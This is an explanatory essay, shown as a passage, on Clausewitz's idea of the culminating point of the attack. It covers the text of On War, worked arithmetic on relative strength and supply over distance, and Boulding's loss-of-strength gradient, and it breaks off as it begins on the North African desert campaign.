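# The culminating point of the attack and the limits of expansion

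## What Clausewitz meant by the culminating point

The culminating point of the attack is the moment in an advance when the attacker has just enough strength left to stop, switch to defence and hold what it has taken. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that an attacking army usually grows weaker relative to its enemy as it advances, so an offensive that does not end the war will in most cases reach this point. An army that halts there can keep its gains and bargain with them, but if it presses on, it risks a counterattack that does far more damage than the extra ground was worth.

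### The author and the manuscript

Clausewitz (1780–1831) entered the Prussian army as a cadet at twelve and first saw combat at thirteen. The campaign that matters most here is Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia. Prussia, by then a French satellite, agreed to lend Napoleon a corps, and Clausewitz resigned along with about thirty other officers and took a Russian commission. Christopher Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* follows him through the long Russian retreat, the battle of Borodino and the French army's disastrous march back from Moscow. He therefore saw an invader go too far while serving on the side that benefited. He later wrote a history of the campaign, and most of its findings went into *On War*. His notes on the weakening of attacks also list the French in Austria, Prussia and Spain, and the allies in France.

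Clausewitz did most of his work on *On War* in Berlin after 1818. He sealed the unfinished papers in 1830, when the army gave him a new post, and died of cholera in November 1831 without opening them again. His widow, Marie von Clausewitz, published the book between 1832 and 1834 as the first three volumes of his collected works.

The state of the text matters more for this idea than for most of Clausewitz's others, because Book VII, on the attack, is one of the roughest parts of *On War*. In a note of July 1827 he described it as a set of sketches. In a later memorandum he wrote that he had thrown its subjects together hastily, and that he regarded only the first chapter of Book I as finished. Chapter 4 of Book VII, on the decreasing force of the attack, is little more than a numbered list. Chapter 5, which defines the culminating point, is two short paragraphs, partly in note form. Chapter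 22, "On the Culminating Point of Victory", is a much fuller essay, which the editors found among his papers and placed at the end of Book VII. The Liberty Fund's online edition, *On War, vol. 3*, omits this essay, so its readers get the definition and the puzzle at the end of chapter 5, but not the solution.

Clausewitz took the idea seriously. His late memorandum has a short list of propositions that he thought evident, and the last is that every attack becomes weaker as it progresses.

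### The vocabulary

For Clausewitz, an attack aims to take possession of something, normally territory. Defence means warding off a blow, and its distinguishing mark is that the defender waits for the blow. A defender who lets the enemy cross the frontier and then strikes back hard is still fighting a defensive campaign. An attacker also has to defend whenever it rests or guards the country it leaves behind. Clausewitz regarded this unavoidable defensive element as a dead weight on the attack.

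An army's base is the country behind it from which it draws food, replacements and equipment, along with the depots where it gathers them. Its lines of communication are the roads that join it to the base. Supplies, men and orders move along them, and the army uses them if it has to retreat. Clausewitz counted as lines of communication only those roads that the army had organised for the purpose, with magazines, hospitals, posts and garrisons.

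Superiority is the attacker's advantage over the defender in physical and moral strength combined, where "moral" covers things like courage and confidence. It is a relation between the two armies, not a headcount. Colonel J. J. Graham's Victorian translation often uses the word "preponderance" instead.

Freedom of action is the range of courses a commander can still take with forces that are not already committed. A large army can have little of it. After the fighting at Smolensk in 1812, there was a Russian proposal to turn towards Kaluga and draw the French away from Moscow. But the army's transport ran along the Moscow road, and changing direction would have needed long preparation. Although the Russians were in their own country, with space on every side, they could retreat only towards Moscow.

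### Defence as the stronger form

Clausewitz based the idea of the culminating point on a premise he knew to be unpopular, that defence is the stronger form of war. He meant that when both sides have equal means, it is easier to hold something than to take it. The defender keeps what he has whenever the attacker hesitates, errs or rests, and he also has the first use of the ground.

Defence is the stronger form of war, but its aim is negative. It preserves what a side has but does not add to its means of carrying on the war, as conquest does. Clausewitz concluded that a side should defend only as long as its weakness obliges it to, and should switch to attack, the weaker form, once it is strong enough.

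He offered two further arguments. The first is that if attack were the stronger form and also had the positive aim, nobody would ever choose to defend. But a state may defend because it wants nothing from its neighbour, or because the neighbour moved first. The second is that generals who have to fight in two theatres at once attack with their stronger army and defend with their weaker one. This is better evidence, although strictly it is evidence of what generals believe.

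The idea of a culminating point requires only a modest version of the premise, that holding a position takes less strength than continuing to take new ones. If both took equal strength, an army too weak to advance could not safely halt, because it would also be too weak to stay where it was.

### The definition, step by step

Chapter 5 begins with the claim that an attack succeeds because of a present superiority. "Present" here means that the attacker has the advantage at the time and place of the fighting. A larger population or treasury at home helps only once it has turned into strength at the front.

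Clausewitz wrote that the attacker's superiority usually diminishes as the attack goes on, though it may increase. He compared the attack to a purchase in which the attacker gives up military force immediately for advantages that will be useful later, in the peace negotiations.

The decline is in the attacker's strength relative to the defender's. An army can lose men every day and still gain superiority if its enemy loses a larger share of its men. If 100,000 men attack 80,000 and each side loses 20,000, the attacker's advantage rises from 5:4 to 4:3. If the attacker then leaves another 20,000 behind to guard roads and towns, the two field armies become equal without further fighting. Clausewitz granted in chapter 4 that the defender's losses may partly offset, fully offset, or exceed the attacker's weakening, but he thought the last was rare. Whether he was right depends on the balance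 of gains and losses from an advance, and he listed both.

An attack succeeds if the attacker still has some superiority, however small, when the enemy makes peace. Clausewitz wrote that some attacks lead directly to peace, but that these are rare. Most lead only to a point where the remaining forces are "just sufficient to maintain a defensive, and to wait for Peace", which is the culminating point of the attack. Beyond it, the advantage shifts to the defender, whose reaction is commonly much more violent than the original attack.

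Clausewitz defines the culminating point as the last position the attacker can still hold, not as the point of exhaustion. An attacker that has reached it is not beaten and may still be able to advance. The culminating point is therefore much harder to notice than running out of strength altogether.

Chapter 5 then ends with a difficulty. If defence is the stronger form, an attacker with enough strength to keep attacking should always have more than enough to defend, so it is unclear how an attack could ever go too far. In notation that Clausewitz did not use, let *r* be the ratio of the attacker's strength to the defender's, let *a* be the lowest ratio at which the attacker can keep advancing, and let *h* be the lowest at which it can hold. If defence is stronger, *h* is less than *a*, so as the advance reduces *r*, it should fall below *a* before it falls below *h*. The attack would then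 stall while the attacker still had more than enough strength to defend, and overshooting would be impossible.

In chapter 22, Clausewitz in effect solves the problem by letting *h*, the strength needed to hold, rise as the army advances, because a defence improvised deep in hostile country lacks most of what makes defence strong at home. The culminating point is where the falling *r* meets the rising *h*. He even allowed that the usual advantage of defence over attack may briefly disappear or reverse, so that an army can still advance but can no longer safely stop.

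### One culminating point or two

In chapter 22, Clausewitz applied the limit to victory. He argued that winning normally adds to the winner's superiority, but in most cases only up to a certain point. For a whole campaign or war, that point is the culminating point of victory, and pressing the victory beyond it loses more than it gains.

Clausewitz insisted that superiority is a means, and that a commander must stake it to gain something. If the last of it is enough to bring the enemy down, saving it is an error. He was therefore not advising commanders to stop early as a general rule. Napoleon's invasion of Russia shows how the calculation can fail. In Book VIII Clausewitz wrote that conquering Moscow and half of Russia was worth nothing to Napoleon unless it brought him the peace he wanted, which also required destroying the Russian army. Napoleon missed his chance to destroy it, and the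 conquest became "not only useless, but fatal to him".

Readers of Clausewitz disagree on whether the culminating point of the attack and the culminating point of victory are the same. Colonel Hans-Peter von Kirchbach's *Clausewitz and the Culmination Point of Victory* (1989), a study for the U.S. Army War College, separates them by level of war. He places the culminating point of the attack at what soldiers now call the operational level, the conduct of campaigns. It concerns forces that are available at once or soon, and either side may reach it several times in one campaign. He places the culminating point of victory at the strategic level, which concerns the outcome of the war and all the resources of a nation or alliance. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes this division as the usual one.

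Milan Vego's *Operational Overreach and the Culmination Point* (2000) applies a single concept of culmination at every level, from one engagement to the whole war, and to defenders as well as attackers. A defender culminates when waiting no longer improves its position. For Vego, a campaign can contain several culminating points, while a war has only one at the strategic level. Culmination at a lower level can also decide the outcome at a higher one. Vego's example is the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, which failed as an operation and in which Germany lost 100,000 men, 800 tanks and 1,000 aircraft that it could not replace.

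The evidence favours reading Clausewitz as having a single idea. Von Kirchbach concedes that he cannot directly prove that Clausewitz meant to distinguish the culminating point of the attack from that of victory. He relies on there being two chapters, one after the other, with different titles. But the editors put chapter 22 where it is, so the arrangement is weak evidence of Clausewitz's intention, and the two titles may simply come from two drafts. The cross-references also support a single idea. In chapter 2, Clausewitz refers the reader to the chapter on victory for the puzzle about attack and defence, and chapter 5 raises the same puzzle about the attack. Where Book VIII mentions the culminating point of every victory, Graham's translation has a footnote to chapters 4 and 5, the chapters on the attack.

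"Culminating point of the attack" fits a single advance, and "culminating point of victory" fits a campaign or war. Both terms are still worth keeping, because a state can pass the second limit without its army passing the first. The army may halt each offensive in time and still be fighting a war in which the state has already lost more than it can win.

### Slowing, stopping and reversing

Clausewitz's account contains three different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Growth can slow, so that the agent still gains but at a falling rate. It can stop, so that the agent keeps what it has and adds nothing. Or it can reverse, so that the agent loses some or all of what it gained, and perhaps part of what it started with.

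Evidence that growth is slowing is not evidence that it will stop, because something can grow more slowly every year and never stop. Stopping, in turn, does not imply a collapse. Clausewitz wrote that before Napoleon, every campaign ended with the victorious army looking for a point where it could maintain itself in equilibrium, and its progress stopped there even if no retreat followed. A reversal also requires that the agent has taken on more than it can hold and that somebody or something is in a position to take it back.

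An attacker's superiority shrinks during an advance while the conquered territory grows, and this can continue for a long time. An army may therefore advance as fast as ever while losing its ability to hold the ground it takes, and it may go from gaining ground quickly to losing it without slowing down first.

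## How an advance changes the balance of strength

Clausewitz explained the decline of an attacker's superiority by the gains and losses of strength that occur together as an army moves into enemy country. He listed seven gains and five losses in chapter 22 of Book VII. Because he measured strength as a relation between two armies, he counted whatever weakens the defender as a gain for the attacker, and most of the seven gains are of that kind.

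### What an advance gains

In Clausewitz's order, the gains are:

1. The defender's army usually loses more men than the attacker's.
2. The defender loses magazines, depots and bridges, and the attacker has no matching loss.
3. The defender loses provinces, and with them the new forces they would have supplied.
4. The attacker gets the use of some of those resources and can live at the enemy's expense.
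5. The defender's internal organisation breaks down, and nothing works regularly any more.
6. Some of the defender's allies desert him, and other states join the winner.
7. The defender loses heart and partly gives up resisting.

These gains arrive at different times. The defender starts losing men in the first battle. Clausewitz thought a good army usually suffers most at the moment of defeat and then loses less each day until the two sides are back in balance, while a poor army's losses can grow daily. He thought the outcome depended mainly on the spirit of the troops, and after that on the spirit of the government. An attacker who mistakes a poor army for a good one may stop just when he ought to begin in earnest. The defender can also lose stores early, depending on where his depots are, but Clausewitz thought this mattered much less in his own day than the attacker's other gains.

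Clausewitz thought the loss of provinces hardly counted until the invader had a third or a quarter of the country behind him, and that some provinces mattered much more to the war than others. The attacker can also use more captured resources as he advances. But both gains reach the fighting armies slowly and indirectly. Losing a province that would have supplied recruits next spring, for example, does not weaken the enemy in a battle this autumn. Clausewitz warned commanders not to put themselves in danger for the sake of them.

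The breakdown of the enemy's organisation also requires a deep advance, and it depends on the shape of the country. The invader has to cut some provinces off from the rest, and Clausewitz wrote that these soon die, like limbs tied off with a ligature. He was less definite about allies and morale, saying only that these gains probably increase with the advance. But a victory can raise the winner's confidence immediately, and he thought this was sometimes all a successful battle produced.

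### What it costs

An advance can weaken the attacker relative to the defender in five ways. The attacker has to besiege or watch fortresses, and it has to occupy country that has become hostile. It moves away from its resources while the defender retreats toward its own. Other powers may come to the defender's rescue. The defender may also make greater efforts in the face of danger, while the victorious side relaxes.

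Chapter 4 has a different list, which includes casualties and sickness. Chapter 22 leaves casualties out of the losses, presumably because Clausewitz had already set them against the enemy's heavier casualties in the first of the seven gains. The chapter does not list sickness at all, although it can shrink an invading army even if the army never fights a battle.

Most of these gains and losses can operate side by side, so a commander could in principle add them up. Clausewitz made an exception for the last item on each list, because a defeat may stun the enemy or rouse him but cannot do both. Clausewitz thought this difference alone could make the effects of a victory vary enormously, so a commander cannot forecast them by averaging the two cases.

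Clausewitz concluded that, on balance, an advance reduces the attacker's superiority in most cases. He gave no figures, and he declined to give examples because the sheer number of cases was what had made him look for the causes. His judgement drew on long experience of war and wide reading in military history, but he never counted the advances that strengthened the attacker, so he could not say how large the majority was.

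An advance can strengthen the attacker. Frederick the Great of Prussia occupied Saxony at the start of the Seven Years' War (1756–63), and Clausewitz thought this increased the force Frederick could put into the field, because Saxony fitted so well with the territory he already held.

### Only the balance counts

Superiority is relative, so these gains and losses matter only if they change the ratio of strength between the two armies. Vego likewise ties culmination to a decisive shift in relative combat power. Clausewitz noted that the comparison must sometimes include only the forces at the front or at the decisive points, rather than everything in the field.

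A worked example makes this clearer. Suppose that an attacker crosses the frontier with 200,000 men against 100,000. For every 100 km it advances, its field army shrinks by 25,000 through casualties and detachments, while the defender collects 10,000 more men as he falls back. With strength in thousands of men and *d* in hundreds of kilometres:

attacker = 200 − 25*d*

defender = 100 + 10*d*

The figures are invented and measure strength only by number of men, though Clausewitz also included morale. The attacker begins with 200,000 men against 100,000, or 2 to 1. After 100 km it has 175,000 against 110,000, or about 1.6 to 1, and after 200 km it has 150,000 against 120,000, or 1.25 to 1. With *d* as the distance in hundreds of kilometres and strength in thousands of men, the two armies are equal when 200 − 25*d* = 100 + 10*d*. This gives *d* = 100/35, or about 286 km, where each army has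 roughly 129,000 men.

If defence is the stronger form of war, the attacker has not yet reached its limit. If an army on the defensive can hold its ground with 0.8 of its enemy's strength, the attacker can still hold as long as 200 − 25*d* is at least 0.8 × (100 + 10*d*), which is 80 + 8*d*. These are equal at *d* = 120/33, or about 364 km, where the attacker has 109,000 men against 136,000. On these assumptions, that distance is the culminating point of the attack.

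In this example, the culminating point is at 286 km or 364 km, depending on how one defines the term. Von Kirchbach draws each side's strength as a curve and puts the culminating point where the attacker has used up its initial superiority and the two sides are in balance, with enough strength left for a successful defence. That is at 286 km, which is a cautious place to stop because the attacker could still defend itself at 364 km. Clausewitz's "just sufficient" describes a point later than equality, unless holding ground requires equal numbers.

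The limit is sensitive to the rates. If the attacker loses 20,000 men per 100 km instead of 25,000, it can advance up to 429 km and still hold its position. The next table keeps the attacker's loss at 25,000 and changes only what happens to the defender.

| Change in defender's strength per 100 km | Numerical superiority ends | Attacker can still hold at up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 20,000 | 222 km | 293 km |
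| Gains 10,000 | 286 km | 364 km |
| No change | 400 km | 480 km |
| Loses 10,000 | 667 km | 706 km |

With the same losses, an attacking army can go more than twice as far against a defender who is losing strength as against one who is gaining it, so it matters a great deal whether a defeat stuns or rouses the defender. The attacker knows its own rate of loss fairly well. How fast the defender's strength changes matters about as much, but before the campaign the attacker does not know whether the defender will grow stronger or weaker.

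If the defender loses 12,500 men per 100 km, both armies lose an eighth of their original size over each stretch, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the defender loses 15,000, the ratio shifts in the attacker's favor. After 400 km the attacker has lost half its army, but it has 100,000 men against 40,000, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Such an attack has no culminating point, because the defender runs out of men first.

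The example favors the attacker by keeping the strength needed to hold at 0.8 times the enemy's throughout, although that requirement tends to rise as the army advances. If the attacker needed 1.2 times the enemy's strength, it would reach its limit at 216 km, with about 146,000 men against 122,000. Its general could not hold any position beyond that point, even though he would still outnumber the enemy and seem to have every reason to go on.

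In real campaigns, the balance of strength also does not change in a straight line. Von Kirchbach's own diagram has early success giving the attacker its superiority before the decline begins. One battle can shift the balance more than weeks of marching. Vego's example is Midway in June 1942, where Japan lost four large aircraft carriers, 332 aircraft and its best pilots. The strategic initiative then moved steadily to the Allies. Straight lines are good enough for showing what the limit depends on, but a poor way to forecast where a particular army will reach it.

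### Superiority is there to be spent

Clausewitz treated superiority as a means, so he raised and rejected the idea that an attacker should stop early to preserve it. An army that halts with its advantage intact may have neither defeated the enemy nor taken territory that will improve the terms of peace. And although each step forward may use up some superiority, the enemy may still fall before the attacker's superiority runs out.

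In the worked example, suppose the enemy's capital is 250 km from the frontier and taking it would end the war. The attacker would arrive with a slim advantage, 137,500 men against 125,000, but the war would be over. A general who stopped at 100 km would have a far better ratio, but the war would be undecided. Now suppose the capital is 450 km away. The attacker would arrive with 87,500 men against 145,000, well beyond the point where it could defend itself. Here the general should stop short of the capital and bargain with what he has taken. The rates of loss are the same in both cases, and only the distance to the capital differs.

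Clausewitz thought a general could waste his good fortune through excessive caution, which people call method, or rush into disaster without thinking. He believed that most generals err on the side of caution. He was at least as worried about stopping too soon as about going too far, although later writers usually invoke the culminating point as a warning against the latter.

In Book VIII of *On War*, Clausewitz denied that Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 failed because he advanced too fast or too far. Clausewitz argued that nobody could conquer and hold a country of that size with 500,000 men, so Napoleon could win only by frightening the Russian government into making peace, and his only hope of doing that was to reach Moscow before his attack lost its force. If Napoleon had stopped in Lithuania, as his critics thought he should have, Clausewitz believed he would have faced a wretched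 defensive war through the winter.

Clausewitz blamed Napoleon for starting late in the year, for tactics that wasted lives, for neglecting supply and his line of retreat, and for staying too long in Moscow. By his figures, 600,000 men crossed the river Niemen into Russia and 50,000 came back. Without those mistakes, he thought, 250,000 might have returned. The campaign would still have failed, but he would have had no theoretical objection to it, because he considered losing half an army normal for an attempt on that scale.

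This is a better defense of the way Napoleon fought than of his decision to invade. Clausewitz wrote that the campaign failed, and could not have succeeded, because the Russian government stayed firm and the people stayed loyal. If so, Napoleon was using up his superiority on an aim it could not achieve. Clausewitz partly conceded this when he allowed that the expedition itself may have been a mistake. Using up the last of one's superiority is right if it brings the enemy down. Historians can apply that test because they know the outcome, but a commander has only a probability to go on.

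Clausewitz left the weighing of that probability to judgement, but a simple calculation can illustrate it. Suppose that halting safely is worth 1 to the attacker, complete victory is worth 5, and a reverse is worth −3. If the chance of victory is *p*, pressing on is worth 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is above one half. A more valuable victory lowers that threshold, and a more damaging reverse raises it. Vego similarly advises modern commanders to weigh the importance of success against the chance of failure. They may overextend their forces for a time to reach a decision sooner, but this is always risky.

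### Limited aims and total victory

In a war for a limited aim, the attacker wants a province or a fortress and does not plan to destroy the enemy's power to resist. Taking it does not by itself end the war, because the enemy still has an army and a government. The attacker must therefore eventually go on the defensive and hold what it has until the enemy agrees to terms. Clausewitz concluded that the natural goal of a campaign plan is the point where attack turns into defence. The culminating point matters in such a war because the attacker must still be strong enough to defend itself while it waits for terms.

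An attacker who aims to overthrow the enemy may not have to wait for peace. Peace can come while the attacker still has some superiority, in which case the attack ends before it reaches its limit.

Clausewitz thought that Napoleon had made this second kind of war possible among the states of Europe. Before Napoleon, victorious armies stopped at a point of equilibrium. In *Auszüge aus Vom Kriege*, a selection from the German text of *On War*, Clausewitz traced that habit to the way eighteenth-century governments raised their armies. They hired soldiers with treasury money, and each government knew roughly how much money, credit and manpower its rivals had. No ruler could greatly enlarge his army once a war had begun, or replace it if he lost it. Because rulers had little to fear and could not risk losing their armies, they set themselves moderate aims. A typical campaign consisted of one siege,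 or at most two, followed by winter quarters, and even the most ambitious ruler sought only a moderate advantage to use in the peace talks.

The French Revolution removed these restraints. In 1793 war became the business of a people of thirty million, and the means a government could call up no longer had a clear limit. Clausewitz wrote that once Napoleon had perfected this force, its victory over any army of the old kind was never in doubt. Each side now aimed to overthrow its opponent and did not think of stopping to negotiate until the enemy was helpless. France's enemies learned to fight in the same way. In 1813 and 1814 they put about a million men into the field, and within eight months they had carried the war from the Oder to the Seine.

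The culminating point remained relevant after this change. In chapter 22 Clausewitz expected most future wars to be limited, although in Book VIII he was more cautious and called the question hard to settle. In Graham's translation, he says the culminating point will appear in all wars in which the overthrow of the enemy "is not" the military aim, while the modern translation that von Kirchbach quotes has "cannot be". Graham's wording applies the limit to any attacker that chooses a modest goal, whereas the modern wording applies it to attackers that lack the strength for a larger one. The modern wording fits the rest of the argument better, since an attacker able to finish the war at once would not need to work out how long it could hold a province.

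A limited aim does not guarantee a limited war. Frederick the Great could thrust into Austrian territory in the 1740s and 1750s, mainly to gain time, without risking the existence of his state. Austria in 1805 and Prussia in 1806 had an equally modest aim, to push the French back over the Rhine, but their opponent was Napoleon. Clausewitz thought both should have considered the whole chain of likely consequences before taking the first step, including where they could stop the French if things went badly.

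How much territory an attacker has to take before the enemy collapses varies widely. In 1805 Napoleon held Vienna and two-thirds of the Austrian lands, but Austria made peace only after he won the battle of Austerlitz, although Hungary was untouched. In 1807 he had conquered almost all of Prussia, but Prussia's Russian allies were still in the field. The drawn battle of Eylau did not end the war, and he needed a clear victory at Friedland. Clausewitz drew from such cases the rule that an attacker should look for whatever the enemy's resistance depends on and direct everything against it. This is usually the army, but it may be the capital or a stronger ally.

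An attacker that aims to overthrow its enemy needs enough strength to win a decisive victory and then follow it up until the enemy can no longer recover. It also has to be confident that its success will not bring in new enemies strong enough to rescue the old one. Clausewitz held that delay normally helps the defender, but no longer does once the defender has lost all power to strike back. What remains unconquered may then fall by itself, and in his words "the danger of the culminating point is past".

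## Distance and supply

Clausewitz compared a conquering army to an oil lamp whose light shrinks and finally goes out as the oil sinks further from the flame. An army loses men and uses up stores every day, so it needs a steady flow of replacements from its base, and these have further to travel with every march forward.

Clausewitz granted that rich conquered provinces can make up some of the loss, but never all of it. Soldiers, above all, have to come from home. A distant army also takes longer to meet an unexpected need or discover a mistake. If the ruler stays in the capital, the general loses still more time sending questions back and waiting for answers.

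Some simple arithmetic shows how distance does its damage. It works differently for horses and for trucks.

### When transport eats its own load

Suppose that a horse-drawn wagon carries a load *C*, that its team and driver eat *c* per day, and that it covers a distance *v* per day. If the front is a distance *d* from the depot, the journey takes *d*/*v* days each way. A wagon that finds no food on the road has to carry enough for both directions, which is 2*dc*/*v*. It can deliver only what remains, so as a share of the original load:

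delivered share = 1 − 2*dc*/(*vC*)

If a wagon carries 600 kg of food and travels 20 km a day, and its team and driver eat 40 kg a day, a round trip to an army 100 km away takes ten days. The team and driver eat 400 kg, which leaves a third of the load to deliver. At 150 km they eat all 600 kg and deliver nothing. To deliver one kilogram, an army has to send out two at 75 km, three at 100 km and ten at 135 km. Extra wagons increase the amount delivered at these three distances, but not at 150 km, where every wagon arrives with only enough food for its own return.

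The range doubles from 150 to 300 km if the animals can graze for half of what they need. It also doubles if the wagons never return, but this uses up the army's wagons. A chain of depots helps because a wagon near the end of a long trip is mostly empty, while its team still eats as much as before. If full wagons take over at a depot 75 km out, half the load reaches the depot and half of that reaches 150 km, where nothing would arrive without the depot. As the depots get closer together, the share that reaches a distance of *d* km approaches e^(−*d*/150), which is 37% at 150 km and 14% at 300 km. Supply then falls steeply with distance but never reaches zero. The chain requires many more wagons, and guards for the depots.

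### When the round trip takes too long

A truck burns much less than a horse team eats, relative to its load, so its limit is more often time. If *N* trucks each carry a load *C*, drive a distance *v* per day and spend *t* days loading and unloading on each trip, then:

daily delivery = *NC*/(2*d*/*v* + *t*)

A thousand trucks that carry two tons each, drive 200 km a day and need one day for loading and unloading can deliver 1,000 tons a day at 100 km. They deliver 333 tons at 500 km and 182 tons at 1,000 km. The figure never reaches zero, so the limit depends on how much the army uses. An army that needs 400 tons a day reaches its limit at 400 km. With twice as many trucks it could go to 900 km, if the port and the road could handle them.

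An army can go further than this for a while by using up the stocks it carries, and there may be no sign of trouble at the front for some days. Meanwhile, the longer trips wear out the trucks, so *N* falls as *d* rises.

### Armies that lived off the country

Neither calculation describes an army that finds its food along the way. The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* (1977) that most European armies before the First World War fed themselves this way. As Sean Manning sets out the argument in Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's “Supplying War”* (2021), an army before the late nineteenth century could carry all the ammunition it needed, so it mainly had to look for food and fodder. If it was not too large and kept moving, it could buy or seize both locally. In the war of 1870–71 the Prussian army used only 56 rounds of rifle ammunition per infantryman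 and 199 rounds per gun, less than it had set out with.

When a foraging army stopped to besiege a town, or an enemy blocked its path, it soon ate all the food nearby. Hungry armies therefore tended to push on into country they had not yet stripped, rather than halt or turn back. One concrete answer to Clausewitz's puzzle of how an attacker can be strong enough to advance yet too weak to hold is that a foraging army may be able to feed itself only as long as it keeps advancing.

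By 1914 armies needed a continuous flow of ammunition, spare parts and replacement equipment, and conscription had made them much larger relative to the population around them. The German armies that invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food from the countryside, but they could not forage for shells or fuel. Those came by rail, and railways were hard to build and could easily be wrecked. Trucks were more flexible, but they broke down and needed fuel of their own. On van Creveld's account, industrial armies depended on their bases more than Napoleon's did, despite having far better transport.

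Manning finds this model useful for the period before motor transport, but he doubts that it holds outside western Europe. Western European armies needed ovens to bake leavened bread, and he asks how the model would apply to armies that ate rice or flatbread, or to country with plenty of fodder and little grain. He also objects that van Creveld gives numbers throughout the book but doesn't build an arithmetical model from them, as Donald Engels did for Alexander the Great. This gap is serious because, without such a model, it is hard to say how large a foraging army could be or how long it could stay in one place. Foraging also replaces only bread and hay, so Clausewitz's point about soldiers and orders applied to Napoleon's armies too.

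### Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist and peace activist Kenneth Boulding built a general model of how distance affects power between states. His loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which a state's usable strength falls with distance from home. *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes Boulding's summary of it, "the further, the weaker".

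Suppose that state A has a strength of 100 at home, state B has 60, they are 600 km apart, and each loses 0.1 per km. At a distance *x* from A, their strengths are:

A = 100 − 0.1*x*

B = 60 − 0.1(600 − *x*) = 0.1*x*

They are equal at *x* = 500 km, where each has a strength of 50. A is stronger over five-sixths of the distance, and B is stronger over the last 100 km before its home.

Boulding called a state "unconditionally viable" if no rival can overpower it at home. B meets this condition because A's strength falls to 40 by the time it reaches B, which has 60. B is safe as long as the gap between the two home strengths (here 40) is smaller than the strength A loses over the whole distance (here 60). If the rate of loss were 0.05 per km, A would arrive with 70 and could conquer B. Transport that reduces this loss therefore helps the stronger state most, even when both sides have it.

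A forward base has a similar effect. If A kept its full strength up to a base 300 km from home and lost strength only beyond that point, it would again reach B with 70. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), Boulding used this reasoning in the Cold War arms debate. He thought that stationing forces in Europe made more sense for the United States than adding to its total strength, especially its nuclear strength.

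Demarest and his co-authors connect the gradient to the culminating point because a commander who forces a fight where he will be weaker may be overreaching. If A needs only 0.8 of B's strength to hold its ground, A's limit is at 556 km rather than at the point of equality. Boulding's model also leaves out time. In his diagram, A's strength at 500 km is always 50, whereas a real army at that distance loses men every week.

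### Do the data show a gradient?

Boulding admitted in 1962 that strength is hard to measure, and by 1989 he thought measuring it was virtually impossible. Researchers have mostly tested his loss-of-strength gradient indirectly, by asking whether states that are further apart fight each other less.

Pickering studied every pair of states in every year from 1946 to 2001, a total of 553,274 cases, 294 of them with a war. He tried five measures of distance, including the distance between capitals and the shortest distance between borders, and all five had a significant negative relationship with war. By his estimates, an extra 1,000 km between borders goes with about 27% lower odds of war, and an extra 1,000 km between capitals with about 18% lower odds. The difference between near and far pairs depends heavily on the measure used. With average distance, pairs at the 5th percentile were almost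 33 times as likely to be in conflict as pairs at the 95th. Halvard Buhaug and Nils Petter Gleditsch, who used a different measure, had earlier found a ratio of just over three for all militarised disputes.

These results are about fighting, though, and Boulding's claim was about strength. Pickering lists three reasons why neighbours might fight more: they are within reach of each other, they have more to quarrel about, and nearby problems worry them more than distant ones. Only the first reason concerns Boulding's gradient. The link between power and fighting is ambiguous too. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, observes that larger and more powerful countries have stronger incentives to fight as well as greater ability.

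It is also hard to judge strength from wars because records of them may leave out many of the cases in which one side's advantage was greatest. Buhaug (2010) points out in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* that, on Boulding's theory, battles should happen where the two sides' projected strengths are comparable, because a clearly weaker defender should give in without a fight.

A more direct approach is to look at how well armies perform. In 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke report from their research that American military performance gets worse with distance from the United States. This is closer to what Boulding meant, but it concerns only one country, and Hulme and Gartzke do not attribute the decline to strength alone. They argue that a country's interest in a war and its knowledge of the enemy also fade with distance. They write that the United States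 could deploy the full might of a superpower in Vietnam but lost because its resolve was weaker.

There is good evidence that distance reduces fighting and fair evidence that it hurts performance. There is much less evidence on how fast strength declines with distance, and none that the decline is linear. Leaving distance out is still a mistake, as *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues of research on whether equal or unequal power leads to conflict. In Boulding's model, two states with equal strength at home are equally strong only at the midpoint between them, and each is weaker everywhere on the other's side.

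### Ships, aircraft and bases

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the view that military strength falls in proportion to distance was out of date. In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), he argued against it using studies of supply in Korea and in several places where a war might break out. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. In Iran, the United States and the neighbouring Soviet Union could deliver about the same amount. If American forces in Korea had been 2,000 miles further from home, the annual cost of the war would have risen by less than 0.3%.

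Wohlstetter argued that the supply bottlenecks are inside the theatre of war, in its harbours, roads, railways, terrain and climate. The United States might have landed 200,000 tons a day at Calcutta, but either side could have moved only a tiny fraction of that up into the Himalayas, so the capacity of the long sea route did not matter.

This is a strong argument against measuring distance in miles, but it does not show that a state keeps its strength all the way to the front. The Himalayan case suggests that a state loses almost no strength per mile across the ocean and loses it very quickly beyond the port. Demarest and colleagues similarly distinguish straight-line distance from "cost distance", the time, money and other resources needed to get from one place to another. The comparison with China also reflects how much richer the United States was. A rich state can buy ships and aircraft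 and build harbours, so it can lose less strength per mile than a poor one.

Boulding came to think that the gradient was getting flatter. Military Wiki quotes him on a twentieth-century "military revolution" that made armed forces much cheaper to move and greatly extended the range of weapons. But satellite surveillance and missiles designed to keep ships and aircraft away have made it harder to operate near a well-equipped opponent, according to 19FortyFive. Taiwan is roughly 100 miles from mainland China and over 7,000 from the United States. Hulme and Gartzke cite an American admiral who thought China's forces were far inferior overall but could claim rough parity near their own shores.

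A weakness of forward bases is that they depend on other governments. Demarest and colleagues give the example of American bombers flying from Britain to attack Libya, which must take a much longer route if France refuses to let them cross its territory.

### Rommel's road to El Alamein

The desert war of 1940–42 comes close to being an experiment on the effect of distance. The main Axis base was Tripoli, in Libya, and the main British base was Alexandria, in Egypt. Little lay between them except a few usable ports and 1,450 miles of coastal road (Tillson, *Operational Planning and Logistical Sustainment*, 1995). The armies drove each other back and forth along this road, and whenever one side advanced, its supply line grew longer and the other's grew shorter.

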